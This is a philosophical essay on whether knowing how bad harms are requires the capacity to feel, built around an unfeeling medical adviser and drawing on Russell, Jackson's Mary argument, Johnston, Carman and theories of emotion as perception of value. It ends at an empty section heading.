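# Does knowing that harms matter require that anything matter to the knower?

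## What is being asked

People who allocate medical care, award compensation or plan rescues have to judge harms they have never suffered. Philosophers disagree about what such judgement requires. Some hold that knowing that harms are bad requires affect, meaning felt attraction or aversion, including pleasure, distress and the felt side of emotion. On their view, a mind without affect could only repeat what others had told it. Others hold that descriptions and reports can contain everything relevant about a harm, so a mind with enough of them could judge as well as anyone. The dispute belongs to the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and ethics. Carissa Véliz (2021) takes it up in *Moral zombies* because algorithms that feel nothing already help to decide who gets a job and who goes to jail.

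Suppose an adviser has never felt anything, but it reasons well and has read medical textbooks, court awards for injuries and thousands of accounts by patients. A hospital can prevent the harm facing only one of two people. Without help, the woman will have severe chronic pain for a year and then recover fully, and the man will lose a hand. The hospital asks the adviser whom to help.

The woman's year would be bad mostly because of how it would feel. Losing a hand would be bad partly because of feelings such as grief and frustration, and partly because of what the man could no longer do, however he came to feel about it. Someone who doubts the adviser might therefore expect it to judge the pain less accurately than the loss of the hand, and perhaps to overestimate how bad losing the hand would be, since lost functions are easy to identify from a description.

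### What the adviser might achieve, and what it might need

Suppose the adviser recommends sparing the woman her year of pain. The adviser may know that the pain matters. This is evaluative knowledge (knowledge that something is good or bad), which people often get from moral testimony, other people's reports about what is good, bad, right or wrong. It may also know why the pain matters, well enough to explain why and to judge a case that nobody has described to it. It may know how much the pain matters relative to the hand, which is what it means to weigh the two harms. And the prospect of the woman's pain may move the adviser, giving it some inclination to prevent that pain.

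An ordinary person can have one of these achievements without another. A child can learn from a parent that teasing a stammerer is bad without knowing why. A doctor can explain very well why chronic pain is bad and still have no view on whether a year of it is worse than losing a hand. A claims assessor can rank injuries accurately and feel nothing for the claimants. Atiq's *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue* begins with agents who seem rational and well informed but are not moved to care about others' suffering.

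It is a separate question what the knower needs for each achievement. Perhaps it is enough that someone has felt such harms and reported them. Perhaps the knower must have felt them itself at some time, or must be able to feel now. Or perhaps the knower must care about the victim, in the sense that the victim's fate is an object of its own feeling or concern.

In the table below, "yes" means the achievement in the row requires the condition in the column. The answers are those of an imaginary philosopher with fairly moderate views. Real philosophers would fill in the cells differently.

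| | Someone has felt such harms | The knower once felt them | The knower can feel now | The knower cares about the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the harm matters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knowing why | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Knowing how much | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being moved by it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Her answers in the top row depend on testimony. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the microscopic structure of ammonia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes his verdict that the archangel could not know that ammonia has its peculiar smell unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself. The "or" allows that somebody must have had the experience but leaves open whether the knower must have had it. Our philosopher thinks that the badness of pain works the same way, and that the adviser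 can learn from the patients the bare fact that pain is bad.

She is stricter about understanding why pain is bad. She thinks a person must have felt pain at some time, but a memory of it is enough, so a patient who had since lost all feeling could still understand. She also thinks people compare harms by imagining them and noticing how they react, so weighing harms requires a current capacity to feel. Véliz describes something similar when she calls sentience the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which we imagine what an act would do to someone and flinch. But the claims assessor flinches at the injury without caring about the claimant, so the last cell of that row is "no".

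The first two answers in the bottom row are "no" because a person can be moved to prevent a harm that nobody has yet felt, such as the effects of an untried weapon. Only one inference between neighbouring cells holds by logic alone, namely that if the knower must have felt such a harm, then someone must have. Every other inference needs an argument. A writer can easily miss this and, having shown that feeling is necessary for being moved, conclude without further argument that an unfeeling adviser cannot know which harm is worse.

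Véliz's own position would give a different table. She holds that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing pain from experience, though not the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. She also follows Hume in holding that belief without sentiment does not move anyone to act morally. She writes that for a system that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. The hospital might reply that a list with the right weights is what it asked for. Her argument is mainly about moral agency, the standing to act for moral reasons and to answer for what one does. An adviser could lack that standing and still rank the two harms correctly.

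### Acquaintance and description

Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912). A person is acquainted with anything she is directly aware of, without inferring it or relying on any truth about it. When Russell looks at his table, he is acquainted with the particular brown he sees. He can learn truths about the colour, such as that it is rather dark, but they do not make him know the colour itself any better. He knows the table only by description, as the physical object that causes such appearances. Knowledge by description is knowledge that exactly one thing fits some phrase of the form "the so-and-so".

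A person knows her own pleasures and pains by acquaintance, because she can be aware of them by introspection. She knows other people's minds only by description, since she reaches them only through what she perceives of their bodies. So a human adviser would also know the woman's pain only by description. Atiq likewise argues that someone who has felt an exactly similar pain may know many truths about the woman's pain, including truths about its badness, without being acquainted with it. Any advantage the human adviser has must therefore come from acquaintance with her own pains.

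Both sides can find support in Russell. He thought that knowledge by description matters chiefly because it takes us beyond our private experience. Nobody now alive has met Bismarck, but we can know from testimony that he was an astute diplomat. Russell also ranked the things we know by description according to their distance from acquaintance. Bismarck's friends were closer to acquaintance with him than readers of history are, and the longest-lived of men is furthest away, since we know about him only what follows from the phrase. An adviser with thousands of patients' accounts is in roughly the same position as the reader of history, while one that had only a dictionary definition of pain would know pain as we know the longest-lived man.

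Russell held that every proposition we can understand must consist wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted, and that without acquaintance with our own minds we could not imagine the minds of others. The adviser can form the phrase "the state that patients call agony and will give up a great deal to escape". But if "bad" refers to something that one meets only in feeling, Russell's principle seems to imply that the adviser cannot understand the further claim that this state is bad for the person in it. Russell also allowed acquaintance with universals, general ideas such as whiteness or diversity, and a defender of the adviser could say that badness is one of these, open to any mind that can think. Russell put off answering the objections to his principle, so it would be unwise to rest a verdict on it alone.

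### Mary, who has never seen red

Frank Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, tests how much description can leave out by imagining a scientist named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and televised lectures she has learned every physical fact, including all of chemistry and neurophysiology and the causal role of every brain state. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thinks she clearly learns something new, which is what it is like to see red. If she does, there was something she didn't know even when she knew every physical fact, and physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical, is false.

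The gap in Mary's knowledge concerns other people, because she had no experiences of red of her own to know about before her release. When she is released, she discovers that other people's experiences had a feature she had known nothing about. Jackson claims only that she did not know about this feature, not that she could not have imagined it, and he doubts that being better at logic would have helped her.

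David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains no new fact, only abilities: she can now imagine, remember and recognise red. Jackson answers by imagining that Mary, after seeing her tomato, recalls a lecture on scepticism about other minds and begins to worry whether she really knows what tomatoes look like to anyone else. Her abilities don't change while she worries, so, he argues, she must be worrying about a fact. He admits that this is not a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two further readings. Earl Conee holds that Mary gains acquaintance with a quality, but no new fact or ability. Many physicalists hold that she comes to know an old fact under a new concept, which only people who have had the experience can have.

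Jackson changed sides in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. His *Postscript on Qualia* holds that one could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough information about the physical world. If the same is true of pain, an ideal reasoner would not even need the patients' reports.

For the hospital, what Mary gains matters more than whether physicalism is true. If she gains a fact, the adviser is missing a fact about pain, possibly one that bears on the choice. If she gains an ability to imagine, the adviser may know that pain is bad but lack a skill that people use in weighing it. If she gains only acquaintance with the experience, as Conee argues, the adviser could in principle know every truth about both harms. If she gains a new concept of a fact she already knew, the adviser knows the fact too,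 but in a form that might make it hard to see why anyone would mind.

Jackson concedes that lectures in the room could teach Mary that the experience we call "yellow" differs from the one we call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from black. So she could learn how colours compare without having seen any of them. This bears directly on weighing, because the hospital wants a comparison.

Martine Nida-Rümelin's variant of the story, also recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the opposite lesson. Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for one full of arbitrarily coloured objects, with no sky and no pictures of landscapes. She now experiences red, blue, green and yellow, but when shown four coloured slides, she still cannot tell which one matches the way the sky looks to other people. A surgeon who has had a burn, a toothache and a migraine may likewise be mistaken about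 which of them the woman's chronic pain resembles.

Colour is an imperfect model for harm, because seeing red is neither good nor bad in itself. Herbert Feigl's Martian, from 1958, is closer to the adviser. He has no compassion or piety, and he can predict every word and gesture at a ceremony commemorating the armistice, but he lacks the empathy that depends on familiarity with such feelings. It does not follow that there is any value he doesn't know about. That conclusion requires either a further premise, such as Mark Johnston's thesis that feeling reveals value, or a version of Mary's story in which she has never felt pain.

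### Consciousness and sentience

"Has never felt anything" can mean that a being has never been phenomenally conscious or that it has never been sentient. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in at least some of its states. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) distinguishes this from sentience in the narrower sense used by people who work on animal welfare, which is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Birch mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets produced a kind of experiential white noise. An animal with only this kind of experience would be conscious but not sentient, unless the noise felt pleasant or unpleasant.

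The adviser might have no experiences at all, or it might be conscious but not sentient, seeing the hospital corridor and hearing the woman groan without finding either at all unpleasant. Mary is in neither condition, since she could have had headaches in her room. The difference affects the argument from Russell. An adviser with no experiences is acquainted with nothing, so by his principle it could not understand "table" any more than "pain", and feeling would have no special role in the result. The conscious but non-sentient adviser is the better test of whether affect in particular is necessary.

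Birch also gives a reason to think that such an adviser lacks something important. He compares a painkiller that removes the patient's sense of where the injury is but leaves the pain just as unpleasant with one that removes the unpleasantness but leaves the sense of location. Only the second is much use. On this account, pain matters ethically because of its valence, which is how good or bad a state feels, and the adviser has no acquaintance with valence.

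Philosophers disagree about whether valence has to be felt. On one account, valence is an immediate quality of experience, so unfelt valence makes no sense. Peter Carruthers takes valence to be a way of representing something as good or bad for oneself without using concepts, and he allows that such a representation can be unconscious. On his account, the adviser could have valenced states without being sentient, for instance if it represented damage to itself as bad but felt nothing. Some philosophers instead hold that things matter only to living beings with something to lose.

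## Johnston's claim that feeling reveals value

If feeling reveals value, Feigl's Martian lacks both feelings and what they reveal about value. Johnston (2001) introduces this idea in *The Authority of Affect* with an observation about praise. While reading many letters of recommendation as a new department chair, he noticed that generic praise fails to convince, even when it is sincere. Praise convinces when it picks out details, sometimes ones that look like small flaws, from which the reader infers that the writer really admires the person.

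Johnston thinks the connection is general, so that nobody can see the specific ways in which a person, an animal or a situation is appealing or repellent without responding to it with appropriate feeling. Someone who lacks the feeling is "aspect-blind". She looks at the same things as everyone else, but they appear more neutral to her than they are. Her judgements of value become cruder, she stops wanting to do things for their own sake, and her own activity no longer makes ready sense to her. He expects psychologists to find something like this almost a platitude. His use of the word "see" is controversial, because he means that the appeal and the repulsiveness are in the world and that we find them through feeling.

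### Sensuous values

"Beautiful", "charming", "banal", "horrific" and "repellent" are broad terms. Each covers many completely specific qualities, as "red" covers cherry red, and most of these qualities have no good name. Johnston calls the specific qualities sensuous values, and his thesis is about them alone. He thinks that a person who has never been moved by them does not know them, much as a person who has never seen cherry red cannot judge much about its nature. We can take account of judgements about sensuous values in our reasoning once we have made them, but we cannot make them by reasoning alone.

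For Johnston, the ignorant person is someone who has never responded to such values. He does not require her to be strongly moved every time she meets one, since some things deserve only a cool appraisal. He also leaves the emotions aside because he thinks they typically arise after something has attracted or repelled us, so he is not claiming that grief or indignation is itself a perception of value.

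Johnston's account of how feeling could reveal anything starts from taste. Someone sipping calvados is aware of the liquid and of its exact astringency. If she then judges that the calvados is astringent in just that way, she forms her judgement out of the very thing that makes it true (its truthmaker), so Johnston counts it as knowledge even though she has not inferred it from anything. Training can extend what a person senses. A chess master sees a forced stalemate three moves away that a beginner has to work out.

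Affect extends the senses in a similar way, and it extends the imagination too. Suppose a gardener pictures rhododendrons next to cherry laurels. Because she cares about how the garden looks, she attends closely to the image, and a garish clash stands out. Her general interest then turns into revulsion at that clash. She can be wrong about how the shrubs would look together or about whether the combination would be garish. If she is right about both, she has learned something about the value of a garden that does not exist. People who decide about harms are usually in her position, because the harms have not happened yet.

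Johnston admits that affect often misleads. To a driver in a hurry, every slow car seems to be blocking the road on purpose, and a completely corrupt person might become happily absorbed in running a concentration camp. His thesis therefore depends heavily on which feelings count as "appropriate", and he offers no formula for deciding this. On his account, we find out whether a feeling was a good guide by acting on it and seeing whether later experience confirms it.

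### Desires that make sense from the inside

The argument for the thesis depends on what Johnston calls the authority of affect. A feeling can make a desire or an action seem so fitting to a person that she does not ask herself to justify it. This authority is different from the feeling's strength as a motive, because a person can be strongly motivated to do something and still be baffled by her motive.

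Johnston compares affect with perception, using the example of a man who suddenly becomes clairvoyant, but without images. The man cannot help forming detailed convictions about what is happening in the next room, though he neither sees nor hears anything. The convictions would puzzle him, and he would want to know why he should believe them. If he had heard the same events through the wall, he would not normally ask that question.

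Johnston makes the parallel point about desire with an example adapted from Warren Quinn. A man has a powerful urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, though he does not want to open any doors and has no interest in how the knobs feel. On the theory of action associated with Donald Davidson, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to cause and rationalise what someone does, so this urge counts as a desire. Yet the man cannot make sense of what he is doing. Johnston's explanation is that the urge involves no affect, so nothing has revealed to the man anything good about turning knobs.

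Johnston tries to rule out other explanations of the man's bafflement. One is that the man does not judge knob-turning worthwhile. But someone who thinks he ought to gain weight can judge that he should eat a fifth protein bar, find it too unappetising, and leave it, and leaving it makes sense to him. If he forces it down, he may wonder why he is doing so, even though he believes there is something to be said for it. Another explanation is that the urge is neither painful to have nor pleasant to satisfy. But if we add the discomfort and the pleasure, the man resembles someone with a compulsion to wash his hands, and he still finds his own behaviour absurd.

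The last possible explanation, that he does not want the urge, fails. A man who is ruining his life with internet chess does not want his desire to play, but he still understands it perfectly well because he sees what is appealing about chess. Conversely, a professor with mild Tourette syndrome welcomes his urge to shout obscenities in department meetings once he decides that the shouting gives him a useful reputation, but it may still seem as senseless to him as before.

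In the most lifelike case, a lecturer is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. In the middle of the term, he begins to hear his own words as if he were overhearing someone in a bus station. The students are enjoying themselves, but he does not care at all. He believes the course is good for them, but reminding himself of this does not help. He finishes the lecture by willpower because he thinks it is his duty.

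These cases are persuasive about what it is like to act without feeling, but less so about what a person can know without it. The clairvoyant's convictions are puzzling only at first. Johnston himself says that experience of their reliability might justify them. Once the man had that experience, it would be natural to say that he knows what is going on next door. The hospital's adviser could be in the same position. Even if no feeling supported its verdicts on pain, it could have good reason to trust them if they regularly matched those of people who had been in pain.

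The remaining case is the closest to harm. Experienced target shooters often wince and miss when they first try to shoot an animal, even one well within range. Johnston thinks that a primitive revulsion at damaging bodies has shown them something, and that becoming a hunter is partly a matter of learning not to attend to it. The urge to turn knobs is a desire to turn them only as long as the urge lasts, and someone who lost it would have no reason to want it back. A person who feels the revulsion, however, wants to avoid hurting others even at times when she would not mind doing so. If she noticed herself minding less, she would have a reason to try to recover the feeling.

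Johnston holds that the value that feeling reveals is there whether or not anyone recognises it. This helps him answer people who think revulsion is only a psychological force. It also means that the reason not to damage bodies applies to people who have never felt revulsion, but it leaves open whether they could learn of that reason in some other way.

### Feeling projected onto a neutral world

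Johnston's main opponent is the projectivist, who thinks that nothing in the world is really disgusting or appealing and that we mistake features of our own feelings for features of things. Hume wrote that taste gilds and stains objects with colours borrowed from our sentiments. A modern projectivist might add an evolutionary explanation. Ancestors who happened to feel disgust at rotting carcasses caught fewer infections and left more descendants, so we now feel it too. This explains our disgust without assuming that anything is really disgusting.

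Johnston replies that our ancestors could equally well be said to have survived because they detected the disgusting, which included many infectious things. The evidence fits both explanations. He also doubts that survival value could explain the finer varieties of disgust, let alone our responses to the sublime and the banal.

Projectivists also make three more abstract arguments. First, an illusion of value can motivate someone as effectively as a real value would, so the real value seems to explain nothing. Johnston thinks the same reasoning would cut us off from everything we perceive, because hallucinations can also look like the real thing. Second, species differ greatly in what attracts them. Johnston answers that one environment can contain many different qualities, and that vultures may detect something in carrion that we cannot. Third, we can explain our feelings causally without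 mentioning values. Johnston thinks the principle behind this argument is too strong, because it would let us believe only in whatever is most fundamental in physical explanation, which would rule out even carcasses and ancestors.

Besides defending his own view, Johnston objects that a projectivist cannot account for the authority of affect. If all feelings are just effects of a neutral world on us, then the urge to turn knobs and the revulsion at wounding an animal are both mere forces, one driving us to act and the other restraining us. The projectivist may reply that the revulsion comes with a disposition to sustain it. Johnston answers that adding such a disposition to the urge would not make the urge any more intelligible.

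Johnston also thinks believing projectivism would damage us. Proust's narrator decides that honesty requires him to replace "She was very sweet" with "I enjoyed kissing her". In a memoir by Martin Buber, an eleven-year-old boy who loves stroking a horse suddenly notices how much fun it is and becomes aware of his hand. The next day the horse does not raise its head to him, and he feels judged. In both cases attention has moved from someone else to a pleasant sensation. Johnston calls this the pornographic attitude, and projectivism its ideology. He expects some readers to think his earlier arguments end in a standoff, and he hopes this one will break it. That seems unlikely, because a view may be bad for us to believe and still be true, and a projectivist can go on attending to the horse.

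Wedgwood (2001) replied to Johnston in the same issue of the journal, in *Sensing values?*. He thinks Johnston has not convincingly ruled out that a projectivist, or someone who identifies values with powers to cause feelings, could explain all of Johnston's starting assumptions equally well. Speaks (2006), in course notes titled *Johnston on perception of values*, sketches how a projectivist might do this and refers the reader to Wedgwood. The projectivist could combine explanations that Johnston rejects separately, and say that a desire makes sense to the person who has it when they both judge the thing good and take pleasure in it.

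This is a serious reply, because most of the examples lack either the judgement or the pleasure. The man forcing down his protein bar and the lecturer both have the judgement without the pleasure. The compulsive hand-washer has some pleasure, or at least relief, without the judgement. The best counterexample in the paper is a starving man wolfing down Twinkies. He presumably thinks it good to eat and is glad to be eating, but he can still feel that there is something absurd about it. The projectivist can answer that he enjoys the end of his hunger, and that he neither enjoys the Twinkies themselves nor thinks well of them. To refute the projectivist, someone would have to judge a thing good, enjoy that very thing, and still be baffled by wanting it, and it is not obvious that there is such a case.

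More importantly for the adviser, Wedgwood suggests that feelings might disclose objective values even if they are not states in which we literally sense those values. Someone can learn from a pain in her chest that something is wrong with her heart, although she does not perceive her heart, and a cardiologist can learn the same thing from a scan. If feelings disclose values in a similar way, we need a further argument that no one could learn about those values without the feelings, as the cardiologist learns about the heart without the pain. Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, agrees with Johnston that affect is essential to a distinctive kind of knowledge of value, but he too rejects the comparison with the senses. A person grieving for a friend can distinguish the hurt in her own experience from anything about the death, and Vanello argues that a satisfactory theory has to allow for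 this difference between feeling and sight.

### Values as powers to cause feeling

A dispositionalist agrees with Johnston that some things really are disgusting, but she thinks that to be disgusting is to be disposed to produce a certain response in us under certain conditions. Many philosophers think of colours this way.

Johnston argues that the dispositional view is either circular or misrepresents our judgements. Suppose ethereal beauty is the disposition to appear ethereally beautiful. If the appearance presents us with ethereal beauty itself, then the property is one of its own ingredients, which he thinks is impossible. The dispositionalist might answer that the appearance contains only a way of presenting the property, M. Johnston then arranges properties in levels, so that each is built from things on lower levels and is on the same level as the ways of presenting it. M should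 therefore be on the same level as ethereal beauty. But if ethereal beauty is a disposition to put us in touch with M, it is built from M and must be one level higher.

The dispositionalist can escape the circle by saying that the response is a mere feeling that presents nothing. Beauty is then like the property of being pleasantly hallucinogenic. Suppose hemlock tea gives one person pleasant hallucinations but has no such effect on anyone else. She will conclude that it is pleasantly hallucinogenic for her, and she will not tell the others that they are missing something in the tea. But if nobody else is moved by a landscape that she finds ethereally beautiful, she must conclude either that she was wrong or that they are missing something. Johnston says she cannot conclude that the landscape is just beautiful for her, so beauty cannot be a power to produce a mere feeling.

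Carman (2009), in *What's Really Disgusting*, defends dispositionalism against Johnston. On her account, a sensuous property involves the object, the perceiver and the conditions. She accepts that the account is circular but argues that the circularity is harmless and even counts in the account's favour. She follows David Wiggins, who observed that we may be unable to say what a certain reaction is without mentioning the property that provokes it. Rotting meat and a piece of bad music have little in common physically. We call both disgusting because of how we respond to them, and we can hardly describe that response except as disgust.

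Carman argues against Johnston by appealing to disagreement. Two people with excellent hearing listen to a flawless performance of Elgar's cello concerto, and one finds it ethereally beautiful while the other finds it repulsive. It seems impossible to show that either is mistaken, so Johnston would probably say that they are detecting different features. Carman objects that the concerto would then be both good and bad in itself, and we would learn nothing about what it is really like. If the property they detect includes a relation to the listener, there is no puzzle, because the listeners have different histories.

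This seems too quick, because sensuous values are very specific, and the concerto can without contradiction be beautiful in one precise way and cloying in another. Carman's own view also has a difficulty. She appeals to standard perceivers in normal conditions to explain why so many of us find rotting meat disgusting, but she does not want to call someone abnormal for disliking Elgar, and she admits to having no clear-cut account of who the standard perceivers are.

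Carman raises a harder problem for Johnston. If disgustingness exists independently of minds, we would expect to have more than one way to find out about it, just as we can see that a table is square, feel that it is square, or work it out from measurements. Johnston says that sensuous values exist independently of minds but that we can discover them only through affect, so he needs to explain why there is no other way. Carman's explanation is that the feeling is part of what the property is. The paper *Affect, Value, and Objectivity* attributes a similar view to Nietzsche, on which we are acquainted with many values through emotions, and those values depend on affective states but are still objective in a qualified sense.

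A person can accept that feeling is necessary for knowing sensuous values and still reject Johnston's account of what those values are. But how much an unfeeling adviser would miss depends on which account is true. If projectivism is true, there are no values for the adviser to miss, only human reactions, which people can report. If dispositionalism is true, the adviser could find out which things have the power to disgust people by studying people, as a pharmacologist who has never hallucinated can find out which mushrooms are hallucinogenic. Carman would say that the adviser still did not know disgustingness itself, since it had never felt disgust. Even so, it would know which things were disgusting. Johnston's account is the only one of the three on which there is clearly something in the world, beyond people's reactions, that the adviser might fail to detect.

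### Which harms are sensuous values?

Johnston draws his examples mostly from music, gardens, chess and love, and he does not say which harms his thesis covers. Agony looks like the best candidate, since "horrific" is on his list. A person who watches someone in agony and feels no revulsion may well miss the particular way the sight is horrific.

But how horrific something is to watch is different from how bad it is for the victim. An operation under general anaesthetic can be horrible to watch and only benefit the patient. The woman in the hospital may have a year of severe pain and show very little of it. The gardener can learn from her revulsion only if she pictures the shrubs correctly. Someone who relies on imagination to judge the woman's year has a worse version of this problem, because they have to imagine correctly how the pain feels.

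Pain itself does not fit Johnston's account of sensuous values very well. If a sound is painful only to a woman with a migraine, other people who hear it are not overlooking anything in the sound. So by the test he applies to the hemlock tea, being painful is just a power to cause a feeling. Carman notes a similar contrast in how we talk. When a knife cuts us, we don't think the pain belongs to the knife, but we do think the disgustingness of rotting meat belongs to the meat. Still, everyone ought to agree that the migraine is bad for the woman who has it, so its badness is relative to the victim but not to the person judging it.

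Johnston treats pains and pleasures in this narrow sense separately from affective desire. He says it is entirely intelligible why someone in extreme hunger would want to get out of that state, and the explanation doesn't require an appealing or repellent object. There may be a good argument that only a being that has felt pain can know how bad pain is, but it would have to rest on what pain is like, not on Johnston's claim that affect detects values in the things around us.

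Disfigurement fits the list of sensuous values better, but it also shows the risk of relying on that list. Some people find a badly scarred face repellent. Johnston could deny that their reaction is appropriate, and he does distinguish responses produced by careful attention from visceral prejudices that people bring to what they see. But even if the face did have a repellent quality, the harm to the scarred woman would lie instead in how strangers treat her, what she feels when she looks in a mirror, and perhaps what she can no longer do. Some of that is a matter of feeling, but she could tell an interviewer about a good deal of it.

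The badness of an early death is further from anything that one can sense. Someone who dies in her sleep at twenty may feel nothing, and her death may be less distressing to see than that of a man who dies at ninety after a long illness. Most people would still think her death worse for her, because of the life she would have had. Imagination helps to some extent, since her lost years would have contained particular friendships, jokes and summer evenings, and Johnston can say that one has to have enjoyed such things to know their value. But one only has to compare to see that losing sixty years of them is normally worse than losing five. Johnston leaves that kind of accounting to reason, and an adviser could do it if it could learn from other people how valuable those things are.

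Feeling may even mislead us about lost opportunities. A girl whose parents keep her out of school, and who never finds out what she might have done, could be content, and a visitor who met her would see nothing repellent. The visitor would have to learn about the harm by comparing her life with lives she could have led. The loss of a hand is an intermediate case, since the injury at least is shocking to see.

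Some passages of the paper suggest a broader thesis that would cover all of these harms. Johnston writes that our considered beliefs about value, when we have formed them from experience and not just picked them up by convention, summarise the feelings we have had and how well those feelings have stood up. He is arguing against philosophers such as Thomas Scanlon and Derek Parfit, who start from beliefs about what is valuable. On the broader thesis, even the belief that an early death is bad would ultimately depend on feeling. But the examples of the doorknobs, the protein bar and the lecturer do not support this thesis, because they show only that acting on a belief without feeling can seem hollow, not where the belief came from or whether it is true.

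The lecturer's case is rather encouraging for the adviser. The lecturer has lost all feeling for his course but still believes it is valuable, and nothing in the story suggests he is wrong. Johnston compares people who do the right thing without any feeling for it to an archer with no fingers who wins a gold medal, and thinks it would be a mistake to treat such an archer as the ideal. Still, the archer hits the target, and a hospital choosing between two patients might care mainly about making the right choice.

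The lecturer, however, once cared about his subject, and the adviser never has. Johnston says that without feeling we would be like an old chef with great recipes who has lost his sense of smell. Such a chef could keep cooking excellent dinners for years, but he would have trouble when the fish had spoiled or when he had to cook without a recipe. By analogy, one would expect an adviser with thousands of patients' accounts to do well on common injuries and to be least reliable about harms nobody had yet described.

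Johnston thinks that a chess master who stops caring about the game will gradually see less on the board, because his interest directed his attention. He also acknowledges that computers, which have no interest in the game, could already beat every human player by brute calculation. But the rules of chess determine who has won, so a programmer can check a program's evaluations against results. No rule determines whether the hospital chose the lesser harm when it spares the woman her year of pain and the man loses his hand.

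## Whether emotions perceive value

Johnston left grief, fear and indignation out of his claim that feeling reveals value, but many philosophers of emotion make them central to their accounts of how it does so. According to the perceptual theory of emotion, emotions present values to us much as the senses present colours and shapes. Milona, who defends a version of the theory in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, quotes Sabine Döring's example of someone who is indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. The punishment seems to her to be really unjust, just as a cat on the mat seems to someone who sees it to be really there. If this is right, feeling could reveal harms that are not repellent to look at. A visitor who met the contented girl whose parents kept her out of school might see nothing wrong with her and still be indignant at what they had done.

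According to the theory, when a person is afraid of a dog, for example, the dog seems dangerous to her, and this gives her some justification for believing that it is. Döring infers the justification from the way things seem. In *Affective Justification*, Harrison (2021) quotes Christine Tappolet's similar view that, other things being equal, someone who is afraid of a thing is justified in believing that it is fearsome.

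Mitchell's *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* lists a 2006 paper by Julien Deonna among the defences of the perceptual view and a 2012 book by Deonna and Fabrice Teroni among the criticisms. Deonna and Teroni hold that fear of a dog is a felt bodily attitude towards the dog. The danger is not part of what the fear is about, though the fear is correct only if the dog is dangerous. Mitchell replies that they also take the danger to consist in the dog's ordinary features, so anyone aware of those features is aware of the danger. That doesn't seem to follow, because a toddler can stare at a dog's bared teeth without the dog seeming at all dangerous to him.

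A person can accept either half of the perceptual theory without the other. Michael Brady grants that things seem valuable to us in emotion but denies that this justifies any belief. Conversely, an emotion could justify a belief without presenting anything. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, describe externalist theories, on which a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. If there is usually a threat when people are afraid, then fear, much like the chest pain in Wedgwood's example, can justify the belief that there is one.

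Even if the whole theory is true, the hospital's adviser could still know that harms matter. Sight presents shapes and justifies beliefs about them, but there are other ways to learn about shapes, as with Carman's square table. Ruling out the adviser's knowledge requires the stronger view that Milona calls sentimental perceptualism. It holds that all substantive knowledge of value ultimately depends on emotion, as all knowledge of the physical world depends on perception. Substantive knowledge does not include truths that follow from the concepts alone, such as that two situations cannot differ in value without differing in some other way.

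### How emotion resembles sight

Someone who looks at a red table can say that it is red without reasoning from anything else she believes. Mitchell thinks that someone disgusted by a public execution can say just as directly that it is disgusting. On his view, her judgment is quick, and the experience itself justifies it without any further premise. But this justification is provisional. Someone who learned that she had eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms could no longer trust her eyes about the table, and a short-tempered man who takes anger-management classes should not trust his impression that a colleague has insulted him.

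Emotions also resemble perceptions in that they can persist despite contrary belief. A stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and a climber in a secure harness may still fear a fall that she knows won't happen. Mitchell uses such cases to argue against the older view that an emotion is, or contains, a judgement of value. If that view were right, someone who feared a spider she knew was harmless would believe both that it was dangerous and that it was not, but she does not seem to hold such contradictory beliefs.

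Emotions that perceive value without inference could give evaluative knowledge a starting point. If every belief about good and bad rested on another such belief, a sceptic could always ask what supported the last one. An emotion might support it without itself being inferred from another belief. Harrison adds that everybody agrees we have emotions, whereas critics find a special faculty of evaluative intuition mysterious.

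### Why are you afraid of that dog?

It is natural to ask a man why he is afraid of a dog, but odd to ask him why he sees an oak tree, unless we want to know how vision works. Brady concludes that having an emotion can never establish what is valuable in the way that seeing a tree can establish that it is there, because we still need reasons for the emotion. Deonna and Teroni make a similar point about a man who says he judged a remark offensive because it made him angry. Before agreeing, we would want to know what was said and with what intention.

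Mitchell answers that it is sometimes out of place to ask why someone feels an emotion. Nobody who understands the situation asks a bereaved woman why she is sad that her relative has died. An acquaintance who hasn't heard may ask why she is sad, but only to learn what has happened, and once she tells him he has nothing left to ask. When we do ask why, Mitchell thinks it is because an emotion can go wrong in several ways. A person afraid of a house spider takes it to be dangerous to her. She can be mistaken about the spider or about its relation to her, since house spiders are dangerous to flies but not to people. She also feels disapproval of the spider, and seeing a table involves nothing similar. It makes sense to question emotions more often than perceptions, but it doesn't follow that no emotion is ever good enough.

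The bereavement is a fairly weak example for the view that we know about loss through emotion. The acquaintance stops asking because he now knows that someone she loved is dead, and he could have inferred from this alone that the death was bad for her. Mitchell anticipates this objection and replies that her loss can hardly be separated from her grief, since the grief constitutes her sense of loss. But a sense of loss is different from the loss itself, since her relative's death would still be a loss if she were too numb to grieve.

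A better reply, which Mitchell takes from Peter Poellner, is that we ask for reasons for some perceptions too. It makes sense to ask someone why they see a smile as malicious, because whether it is malicious depends on other features of the face, which they may have misread. Values also depend on other features of things, so if emotions perceive value, we should expect to ask for reasons for them too.

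Brady has another argument that emotions cannot justify beliefs about value. Many philosophers think that to judge a dog dangerous is partly to judge that fear of it is appropriate. If so, someone who gives her fear as a reason for the judgement is treating her being afraid as evidence that her fear is appropriate. Mitchell replies that her reason is the danger she seems to find in the dog through her fear, not the fact that she is afraid.

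### What fear depends on

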